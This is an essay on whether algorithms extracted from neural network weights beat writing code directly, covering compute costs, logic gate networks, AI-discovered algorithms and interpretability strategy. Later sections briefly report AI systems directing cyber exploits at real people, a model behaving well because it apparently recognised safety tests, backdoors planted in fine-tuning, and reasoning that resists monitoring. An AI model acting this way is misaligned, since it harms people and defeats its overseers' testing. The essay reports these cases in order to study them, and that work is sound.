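### Progress on random networks

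ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a random network's average output without running it on any input. Their method starts with the statistics of the inputs, such as averages and correlations, and works out how each layer changes them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. It did especially well on rare events. In practice it was often slower than sampling, because the researchers had not optimised it for real hardware.

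Random weights contain no learned algorithm, so this result does not yet help to check one. The method first assumes that activations follow a bell curve, then corrects for the simplest departures from it. Training can make much more specific departures important. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) describes handling these as a much harder problem that ARC is still working on. ARC has since launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve the estimates, again for random networks.

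Even if ARC's approach succeeds on trained networks, it might not produce an algorithm that people can read. ARC expects the explanation of a large network to be a formal object, possibly as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. Another program would use this object to compute the estimate. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

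## Does an extracted algorithm cost less to run than the network?

ARC wants its mechanistic estimates to need less computation than sampling does. Understanding a network might also make its answers cheaper to get in the first place. Three kinds of saving are easy to confuse here:

- *Dropping the overhead.* A short procedure may be buried in large matrices, and ordinary code can carry out the same steps without them.
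- *Replacing the procedure.* Once people know which function a network computes, they may know a better way to compute it.
- *Avoiding repeated runs.* Someone who wants to know how often a network fails can sometimes deduce it from the weights, as ARC did for its ten-weight network.

Avoiding repeated runs helps people who test a network, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for any single answer. Modular addition is a good case for measuring the other two, because both the learned method and the best method are known exactly.

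### The cost of one sum

Almost all the work in a transformer consists of multiply-adds, in which the computer multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied stores 128 numbers at each of its three positions, and its MLP layer has 512 neurons. In each attention head, the equals sign supplies a list of numbers called a query, and every position supplies a key to compare with it and a value to pass on. From these sizes one can count the multiply-adds for a single sum:

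| Part of the network | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|
| Keys and values for three positions | 98,304 |
| Query and attention output at the equals sign | 32,768 |
| Comparing keys and averaging values | 768 |
| MLP layer | 131,072 |
| Scores for the 113 candidates | 14,464 |
| Total | 277,376 |

The count leaves out minor work such as applying ReLU and finding the highest score. It also assumes that the program computes the later steps only at the equals sign, where the answer appears. A standard implementation computes them at all three positions, which raises the count to more than 600,000.

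An engineer could remove much of this computation without knowing how the network adds. The equals sign never changes and each input has only 113 possible values, so the engineer can do most of the attention arithmetic in advance and store the results in tables. Multiplying neighbouring weight matrices together beforehand removes more. Together, these changes leave about 65,000 multiply-adds per sum and don't alter the scores.

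Writing out the wave method as code reduces the computation far more. The program looks up the cosines and sines of both inputs at the five key frequencies. Applying the angle-addition identities takes four multiply-adds per frequency, or 20 in all. Scoring each candidate takes two per frequency, or 1,130 for all 113 candidates. The total is 1,150 multiply-adds, about 1/240 as many as the network uses.

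Ordinary code can use one frequency instead of five, which reduces the operation count to 230. The right answer is then ahead by only 0.0015, but arithmetic with 16 decimal digits is precise enough to detect that difference.

And someone who knows that the network adds modulo 113 would write this instead:

```
total = a + b
if total >= 113:
    total = total - 113
```

| Method | Operations per sum |
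|---|---|
| The network | 277,376 |
| The network with stored tables | about 65,000 |
| Waves, five frequencies | 1,150 |
| Waves, one frequency | 230 |
| Add, compare, subtract if needed | at most 3 |

Going from the network to the five-frequency code removes the most operations, but going from that code to the three-line program is a larger relative reduction, a factor of about 380. More importantly, the three-line program uses nothing from the learned method, so knowing the function is enough to get the whole reduction. The gap between the two programs also widens as the modulus grows, because the five-frequency code scores every candidate while the three-line program still needs three operations.

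A table of all the answers could replace this network without anyone understanding its algorithm. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so the table fits in 13 kilobytes, and each sum takes a single lookup. But with a modulus of a million, the table would need a trillion entries.

### A recovered method slower than the textbook one

Cohen and colleagues derived Spectral Line Navigation from a transformer that finds shortest paths. It shows that a recovered method isn't necessarily efficient, although it certainly takes less computation than the network. With the layer sizes they list, the network needs about 6.3 million multiply-adds per token, and a graph with 45 edges takes about 150 tokens to write down, so the network performs nearly a billion multiply-adds before it outputs the first step of the path.

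The extracted method only has to find eigenvectors of its edge-by-edge table. The number of operations needed to find all of them grows with the cube of the number of edges. For 45 edges, the cube is about 91,000, and finding all the eigenvectors takes a small multiple of that many operations.

Breadth-first search visits each node once and looks at each edge at most twice, so it takes at most 100 steps on the same ten-node graph, which has 45 edges. On a graph with 1,000 edges it takes at most about 3,000 steps, while the cube of the number of edges is a billion. Computing only a few eigenvectors can be faster, but the methods for doing so multiply by the table repeatedly, and a single multiplication for the ten-node graph already involves 765 non-zero entries. Unlike the spectral method, breadth-first search is also exact.

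Extraction removed the network's overhead but left a procedure that nobody would choose for the job. Gradient descent found a procedure that suits two layers of attention, and nothing in training favored one that suits an ordinary processor.

### Networks made of logic gates

The largest measured savings come from networks built as logic circuits from the start. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) replaces the usual neurons with logic gates such as AND and XOR. Each gate computes one of the 16 possible functions of two bits. The wiring between gates is random and fixed, and training determines which function each gate computes.

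Gradient descent can't switch from one gate to another in small steps, so during training each neuron outputs a weighted average of all 16 gates, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. Signals can be any number between 0 and 1 during training, so AND becomes *ab*, OR becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*, and XOR becomes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, the same formula that the Discrete Transformer produced for parity. If a neuron gives equal weight to AND and OR and its inputs are 0.9 and 0.2, AND gives 0.18 and OR gives 0.92, so the neuron outputs 0.55. After training, each neuron keeps only its most heavily weighted gate. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this last step changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

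These are the times per image that Petersen and colleagues report for MNIST, on one thread of an ordinary processor (CPU) and on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large networks:

| Network | Accuracy | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 22.6 million weights | 98.40% | 2,200 µs | 0.819 µs |
| Logic, 384,000 gates | 98.47% | 7 µs | about 0.05 µs (estimate) |
| Ordinary, 118,000 weights | 97.92% | 14 µs | 0.0124 µs |
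| Logic, 48,000 gates | 97.69% | 0.625 µs | 0.0063 µs |

The largest speed-up, about 300 times on the CPU, comes from comparing the two larger networks. But the large ordinary network is a very inefficient way to gain half a percentage point. Between the two smaller networks, the speed-up is about 22 times.

Both figures shrink on the GPU, to about 16 times and 2 times. GPUs have circuits built for multiplying matrices, and decades of engineering have gone into using those circuits fully. A method that needs far fewer operations can lose most of its advantage if the chip performs those operations less efficiently. The logic network used only about 7% of the GPU's capacity, so better software might recover some of the advantage.

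The CPU times also depend on processing many images at once. A 64-bit processor can hold one bit from each of 64 images in a single number and apply a gate to all of them together, so someone classifying only one image would not get the full speed.

Logic networks do best on hardware that matches them, such as a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose gates engineers can rewire after manufacture. Thompson's evolution experiments used one. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) tested a new design mainly on CIFAR-10, where the earlier design had stalled at 62% accuracy. The earlier design connected its gates at random, regardless of which pixels were next to each other. The new one applies the same small tree of gates at every position in the image, and with 61 million gates it reached 86.29%.

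A smaller version with 16 million gates classified 80.17% of images correctly and took 24 nanoseconds per image on an FPGA. FINN, an earlier design with almost the same accuracy, took 45.6 microseconds, about 1,900 times as long. FINN ran on a different chip, so the number of gates is a fairer comparison, and FINN needs 901 million, 56 times as many. The researchers did not build the 61-million-gate version in hardware.

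### Translating a network or training a circuit

Translating a network into gates is different from finding a short procedure in it, as FINN's size shows. FINN starts from a binary neural network, whose weights are single bits, and a chip must then perform that network's matrix multiplications. According to the 2024 paper, each single-bit multiply-add takes about eight gates.

Benamira and colleagues had converted an image classifier more directly, turning each neuron into a truth table and then into gates. Their larger circuit scored 70.75% on CIFAR-10 with 189 million gates. Petersen and colleagues trained a circuit that scored 71.01% with about 3 million. The converted circuit computes what the original network computed, which matters to anyone who has to verify that network. But an exact translation can't remove the overhead of the original design.

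Designers can also train a network to use less chip area. An XOR gate takes up about twice the area of a NAND gate, so Fieldhouse and Tang (2026), in *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, added the expected area of each gate to the error that training minimises. On MNIST, this cut the total area by 35% and lowered accuracy from 98.04% to 97.66%. They then laid out a narrower network as a custom chip, but only in simulation. It would classify 41.8 million digits a second with about 97% accuracy while using 84 milliwatts, or 2 billionths of a joule per digit. A table in the same paper gives a much lower energy figure, which doesn't fit that speed and power. *LILogic Net* (2025) describes designs of 6,000 and 8,000 gates that were sent for manufacture.

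Some of the computation is needed only during training. *Differentiable Logic Gate Networks for Low-Latency EEG Classification on Edge Devices* (2026) lists 49,024 trainable numbers for a circuit of 3,064 gates that classifies recordings of brain activity. During training, each gate has 16 numbers, one for each function it could become. Once trained, the circuit computes only the function chosen for each gate. An early network with 5 million gates took 90 hours to train on one GPU, though Petersen and colleagues later made training much faster.

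It is also unclear how far the approach scales. Ordinary networks usually gain from extra width, but when Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) widened a logic network in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off. Many of the added gate trees were near copies of existing ones. Two trees in the first layer differed by an average of 3.05 truth-table entries when the layer had 128 trees, but by only 1.86 when it had 512. Sending each image to only one group of trees raised the average difference to 4.89 and improved accuracy.

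None of these circuits is an algorithm that a person could explain. Each is a complete program in a narrow sense, because its gates are exact and it runs without any weights. But it has thousands or millions of gates, and nothing labels what the intermediate bits stand for. The circuits are faster because the arithmetic has been removed, which can be done without understanding what the arithmetic was for.

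### Tasks without a short program

Some tasks, such as deciding whether an email is urgent, have no short algorithm to extract. "The camera-ready deadline is 11:59, and the PDF still does not compile" is urgent, while an advertisement for the last day of a sale is not, even though it contains the word "today". A program that searches for keywords will misclassify some emails like these, and adding rules fixes only some of the mistakes.

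Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026), in *Program-as-Weights*, reduce the computation needed to run such tasks without producing code. A developer describes the task in plain language. A 4-billion-parameter language model, called the compiler, then tidies up the description and adds examples. It also produces an adapter, which is a small set of weight adjustments. A 0.6-billion-parameter model loads both the new description and the adapter, and does the task on the developer's own computer. Compiling takes 2.33 seconds on the researchers' server. Each compiled task adds a 23-megabyte file, and all of them share the same small model.

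This system gave the exact expected answer 73.78% of the time on FuzzyBench, the researchers' own collection of such tasks. Qwen3-32B, a model with over 50 times as many parameters, scored 68.70% when given the description directly. Python programs written by a language model scored 35.81%.

The compiler had trained on other FuzzyBench tasks, and the comparison with the larger model is less favorable outside that benchmark. On four established text-classification datasets, Qwen3-32B led by roughly 2 to 8 points. On 1,618 user-submitted descriptions, the two were about level, at 50.68% and 51.85%.

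Zhang and colleagues compared generated Python with compiled functions on 100 benchmark tasks, each with four test cases. The Python passed all four cases on 30 tasks, where the compiled functions got 80.8% of cases right. It failed every case on 33 other tasks, where the compiled functions got 63.6% right. So where a short program exists, it takes less compute to run and is more reliable. Newer models would probably write better Python, but no short program can do a task that depends on thousands of details of meaning.

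Compiling for longer can raise accuracy. *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) uses larger models to write examples of the task, then fine-tunes the adapter on them. This took 50.9 seconds instead of 3.5, and accuracy rose from 22.4% to 83.6%. The researchers had picked tasks on which the fast compiler never gave an exact match, which exaggerates the improvement. Two functions built this way, for translating into and out of a parody of Claude's prose style, handled 100,747 requests in under two weeks. Compiling them took about a minute each, or roughly a thousandth of a second per request.

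Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the adapters are as opaque as any other weights. The saving comes from replacing a large network with a small one, which doesn't reveal how either network does the task.

### When extraction pays for itself

Extraction is a one-off cost that buys a saving on every later run. It breaks even after

extraction cost ÷ (cost of one network run − cost of one program run)

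runs. If the program costs as much to run as the network, it never does.

For the modular addition network, assume the following:

- A researcher takes one week to extract and test the algorithm, at a cost of $4,000.
- A GPU costs $2 an hour and performs 10 trillion multiply-adds a second on this network.
- The three-line program costs nothing to run.

In an hour the GPU performs 36 quadrillion multiply-adds, enough for about 130 billion sums. Each sum therefore costs about 15 trillionths of a dollar, and extraction breaks even after roughly 260 trillion sums. At a million sums a second, that would take more than eight years. The GPU's speed is a guess, but even if it were a hundred times slower, breaking even would still take trillions of sums. If a language model did the extraction for a dollar, it would take 65 billion.

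A small network is so cheap to run that replacing it saves little. Replacing a large model can save more. If an algorithm extracted for the same $4,000 replaced calls that cost a tenth of a cent each, it would pay for itself after 4 million calls, which a popular service might make in a day.

But the chance of success is much lower there, since ARC has so far failed even on a network with 432 weights. Failed attempts also cost money. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the expected cost of a success is ten times as high, and those 4 million calls become 40 million.

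The formula also assumes that the program's answers are as good as the network's. If the program makes more mistakes, the cost of each run should include the cost of those mistakes. Retraining the network can also restart the count, because a new training run may produce different frequencies or a different method. That matters only to people who need to match the network, since a program that adds modulo 113 correctly stays correct however often someone retrains the transformer.

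## When is reading an algorithm from weights better than writing one directly?

A language model can write a three-line program for addition modulo 113, which costs a fraction of a cent and doesn't require taking a network apart. AI systems now also write algorithms that no person had found. Extracting an algorithm from weights therefore has to offer some advantage over asking an AI system to write one.

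### Searching through programs

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind described FunSearch, which gets new algorithms out of a language model by sampling an enormous number of guesses. A person supplies a program with one function left open, and an evaluator, which is code that runs the program and scores the result. FunSearch then repeats a loop:

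1. Take two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring those with high scores, and put them in a prompt with the better one last.
2. Have the language model write the next version.
3. Run it. If it crashes or breaks a rule, throw it away, and otherwise store it with its score.

The database holds several separate populations of programs. FunSearch periodically erases the weaker half of the populations and restarts each erased one from a good program in a surviving population, which keeps the search from settling on one idea too early.

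FunSearch's best-known result concerns strings of eight digits, each of them 0, 1 or 2. Three strings form a line if, at every place, their digits are all the same or all different. The problem is to choose as many strings as possible without including a line. FunSearch wrote a function that gave each of the 6,561 strings a priority, and fixed code went down the list, adding every string that did not complete a line. After about a million samples, FunSearch found a function that yields 512 strings, beating the previous record of 496. The function is short enough to read. On a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in the code that they had not known about, and used it to find better solutions.

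AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same loop to whole files of code. It uses stronger models to propose edits, and thousands of samples can be enough. Kasanmascheff recounts in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The textbook method uses 64. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that 2-by-2 grids need only seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice to 4-by-4 grids takes 7 × 7 = 49.

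Gradient descent helped produce that result. A multiplication scheme is a table of numbers that specifies which entries to add up before each multiplication and where each product goes. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such tables by gradient descent and rounds the numbers to exact values. The researchers didn't have to interpret the table afterwards, because they had chosen a format in which every exact solution is an algorithm.

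### An algorithm for linear programming

An evaluator can count strings or multiplications, but it can't test whether an algorithm is fast on every possible input. Showing that an algorithm is always fast requires a proof, and AI systems now write proofs too.

Linear programming is the problem of sharing out limited resources when every cost and limit is a simple sum. For example, a bakery that earns $3 on a loaf and $5 on a cake, and has limited flour and oven time, can use a linear program with two unknowns to decide how many of each to bake. George Dantzig invented the simplex method for such problems while working for the US Air Force, and it is still among the most widely used tools nearly 80 years later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025). The permitted plans form a solid with flat faces, and the textbook version of the method moves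 along its edges from corner to corner.

Since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method in 1979, mathematicians have had algorithms for linear programs whose running time grows only polynomially. But the number of arithmetic steps also depends on how many digits the data have. If the bakery's profit on a loaf changes from $3 to $3.0417, the limit on the number of steps rises, even though the number of unknowns and constraints stays the same. A *strongly* polynomial algorithm has a limit that depends only on those two numbers. Stephen Smale listed the question of whether one exists as the ninth of his problems for the twenty-first century. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (2024) gave one only for programs with at most two non-zero entries in each row, or in each column.

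On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts this as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI disproved the same week. The disproof shows that for some solids, even the shortest route along the edges between two corners has more than polynomially many steps, so the new algorithm can't be a textbook simplex method, which moves along edges. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists a third advance, a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal play in a class of games that involve chance but no hidden information.

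There are several more cases from the same autumn:

- In October an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture from the 1990s about how slow certain logic problems must be. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) reports that OpenAI also published an algorithm that counts the solutions of logical formulas faster than the hypothesis allowed. With 100 variables, such a formula has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ combinations to consider.
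- OpenAI's algorithms for multiplying *n*-by-*n* grids bring the number of operations as close as one likes to growth of *n*^2.25, against *n*³ for the textbook method. A later paper proved that no algorithm can do better.
- A new method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, reduces the growth from *n* log *n* to about *n*√(log *n*), according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

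Nobody read any weights to get these algorithms. According to Kasanmascheff, OpenAI credits an unnamed internal model with producing its papers. Nobody knows how that model arrives at its ideas, but this doesn't affect anyone who uses the results, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on its source.

These results describe how running time grows with problem size, and a method whose running time grows slowly can still be slow on problems of ordinary size. According to Root.cz, the practical value of the multiplication and Fourier results depends on how well they run on real hardware. The simplex method has always been fast in practice. Even so, writing algorithms directly has the better record. The closest that extraction has come to a better algorithm for general use is the smaller increment in CountMinSketch. When someone can state a problem exactly, having AI write the algorithm is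 more likely to succeed.

### What a newly written program can't provide

Reading an algorithm from weights is most clearly better when the goal is to understand a particular network. Even a very good new program for the same task would not show how that network works.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in language models before and after fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find behaviours planted during fine-tuning, such as backdoors. They also studied models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models' test scores had dropped, but most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so the scores alone would have made the models seem safer than they were. These findings support looking inside networks, but only weakly support turning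 them into programs, because neither required a complete algorithm.

Networks also use procedures that they can't describe. When asked how it added two numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, but it had combined an estimate of the sum's rough size with a separate calculation of its last digit. A model's explanation may therefore give a textbook method, and only its internals show the method it used. The argument for extraction is weakest where it assumes that some of these undescribed procedures are worth having. Claude's way of adding is worse than carrying. Large models beat every handwritten program at tasks such as judging whether an email is urgent, but most of these skills seem to have no short procedure behind them. To be worth extracting, a procedure must be short, good and not already known, and researchers have yet to find a clear example in a language model.

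Networks trained on scientific measurements or games are more promising than language models, which learn mostly from what people have written. These networks may learn things that nobody has written down, as AlphaZero did with its chess concepts. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that Goodfire found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease inside a network built by Prima Mente. The network models epigenetic data (chemical marks on DNA that influence which genes are active). Goodfire calls the discovery the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

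That description comes from a funding announcement, which doesn't establish whether ordinary statistics on the same data would also have found the biomarkers. But doctors can test a biomarker on new patients whether or not Goodfire understood the network correctly, so a misreading would do little harm. However, the result is a quantity to measure rather than a procedure.

### Learning from a network instead of deploying it

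Chris Olah suggested making this kind of learning the main use of powerful AI. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, set out the idea in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) under the name "microscope AI". It has two steps:

1. Train a network to predict some data, and use interpretability tools to verify that it isn't pursuing aims of its own.
2. Use the same tools to learn what the network has worked out about the data, and let people base their decisions on that.

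The case for reading a network instead of deploying it is that a network that never acts can't carry out a harmful plan, and that people learn more instead of handing over their decisions. Both arguments depend on tools that don't yet exist for large models. The weakest premise is that people could learn enough from a network by reading it. Four grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero but still can't play like it, while anyone who runs the program gets its full strength immediately. A company that only studied its model would lose to one that deployed its own, unless all companies agreed to hold back.

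Developers have instead built AI systems that act. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions AI systems that directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, which a network that is only studied could not do. Microscope AI still makes sense for narrower networks like Prima Mente's, where people want only the knowledge and don't need the network to act.

### Replacing networks with verified code

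In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed using neural networks to discover how to do something and then running something else. Roughly, the plan is:

1. Train a network until it does the task well.
2. Have AI extract what the network learned and write it as ordinary code.
3. State exactly what the code must do, and what it must never do.
4. Have AI search for a proof that the code meets this specification.
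5. Run the code only if a simple proof checker accepts the proof.

Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. A proof checker can be a few hundred lines long, so people could trust code that comes with a proof without trusting the much more capable AI that wrote it. Tegmark's group carried out the whole process on a tiny scale when it extracted a binary adder with MIPS and proved it correct.

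Writing the proofs looked like a serious obstacle in 2023, but it looks much smaller now that AI models produce computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures. Extraction has improved much less. MIPS failed on almost half of its small tasks, and nobody has turned a large model into code.

Writing the specification is even harder. For addition modulo 113 it fits on one line, but nobody can write down exactly which emails are urgent, let alone what it means for a program to do no harm. One could instead prove that the code behaves just like the network, but the code would then make all the same mistakes.

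The option of writing code directly also weakens the case for the plan. If people can specify a task exactly, they can ask an AI for both code and a proof, without using a trained network. Without any specification, there is nothing to prove about the extracted code. Extraction helps when a specification exists and a trained network has found a method that models writing code have missed. The MIPS adder doesn't meet that condition because it uses a textbook method. Extraction has more uses when the specification is partial. For example, an engineer may be unable to define good driving but can still require that a program never exceed a speed limit, which is easier to prove for readable code than for millions of weights.

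### Could extraction speed up AI itself?

Some people who worry about AI risk think successful extraction could be dangerous. A learned procedure can run far more slowly inside a network than as ordinary code, as it did for modular addition. If an AI system could recover its own procedures and rewrite them as fast code, it could become more capable without another training run, and might then be better at repeating the process.

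Another part of the argument is that designers can find algorithms that training can't. Evolution never produced steel bones, because no series of small, useful changes leads from ordinary bone to steel. Gradient descent also moves by small improvements, so it may miss excellent algorithms that an engineer could reach once a clumsy version was written out.

The usual reply is that arithmetic is a special case. Most of what a large model does depends on a vast number of associations, which take up about as much room in code as in weights. Even a program that searches through possible plans needs good guesses about which to try, and those guesses come from something like a network. Code is also harder to keep training and can lose much of its speed advantage on graphics processors. Defenders of the objection correctly answer that nobody has shown that better programs don't exist, but that doesn't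 make the gain likely.

A more persuasive reply is that AI systems already speed up AI development by writing code directly, without anyone having to interpret a network. DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one key operation in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. As long as writing code directly works this well, extracting algorithms from networks adds little to the danger.

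Interpretability has also influenced the design of networks. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues studied state-space models, an alternative to transformers that needs less computation on long texts. These models did badly on the copying task that induction heads perform, so the team designed a new layer to fix the problem. Understanding a circuit can therefore help people build more capable models, even if nobody runs the circuit as a program. Researchers who worry about making models more capable have to weigh that concern against the safety uses of the same knowledge.

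### Should researchers still aim for complete explanations?

If AI can write algorithms directly, the main reason left for reading large models is to understand and control them, and researchers disagree about how complete that understanding has to be. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team is led by Neel Nanda, who had worked out the modular addition network. The team now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller problems with checkable results.

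Part of the reasoning is that an explanation can be satisfying but wrong or useless, and a practical test shows when this has happened. Earlier in 2025, the team had tried to detect harmful requests using features from sparse autoencoders, a popular method for splitting activations into interpretable parts. A simple classifier trained on the raw activations did better.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives an example from Anthropic that shaped this view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in safety tests but often seemed to realise it was being tested. When researchers found and suppressed directions in its activations that represented this awareness, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. They learned something important about the model with a simple method, without knowing what algorithm it was running.

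The pragmatic case is convincing about what helps today. Its weakest premise is that methods that succeed on proxy tasks will also work in the situations people fear most, such as a model that behaves well until a rare trigger appears. A method can pass every available test and still miss the part of the network that responds to the trigger.

ARC published AlgZoo partly to contribute to this debate. It agrees that ambitious interpretability has fallen short, but thinks the field has worked too little on "fully understanding slightly complex models" and too much on partly understanding enormous ones. The networks in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 weights and do tasks that are easy for language models. ARC reasons that anyone who hopes to understand billions of weights must first be able to understand a few hundred easily. It also attributes the shortfall partly to confusion about what an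 explanation is, which it intends its mechanistic estimates to clear up.

A pragmatist could cite ARC's failure with the 432-weight network as support for their view. ARC says its test cases may help researchers reach its goal or help them "reckon with the magnitude of the challenge". It also expects partial success to be useful, for instance in estimating the probability of very rare failures. Such estimates would help in the cases where proxy tasks are least informative, but so far ARC only hopes to produce them.

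Anthropic's interpretability team has also become more pragmatic. It used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms inside models, but Lindsey writes that it now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models put less of their reasoning into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why a model did something harmful, and the answer often depends on what the model represented internally at the time. Both are reasons for urgency, and would apply even if complete reverse-engineering were possible in the long run.

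In October 2026, Cammarata made a new argument for the ambitious side in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. One example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped contour, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. If so, researchers could often study neurons directly, without first untangling them.

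IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Nanda calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nanda also worries that a neuron with an innocent meaning could do something quite different in combination with others, so labelling neurons doesn't guarantee a complete understanding.

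In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. With newer tools, he finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The rise from 1.7% to about 70% is the fairer comparison, and Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading the essay as a jump from 1.7% to 90%.

Even with perfect labels, a reader would still have to work out the procedure, which has more parts in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to predict text almost as well as they do intact. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, so someone tracing a single prediction would have that many more to follow.
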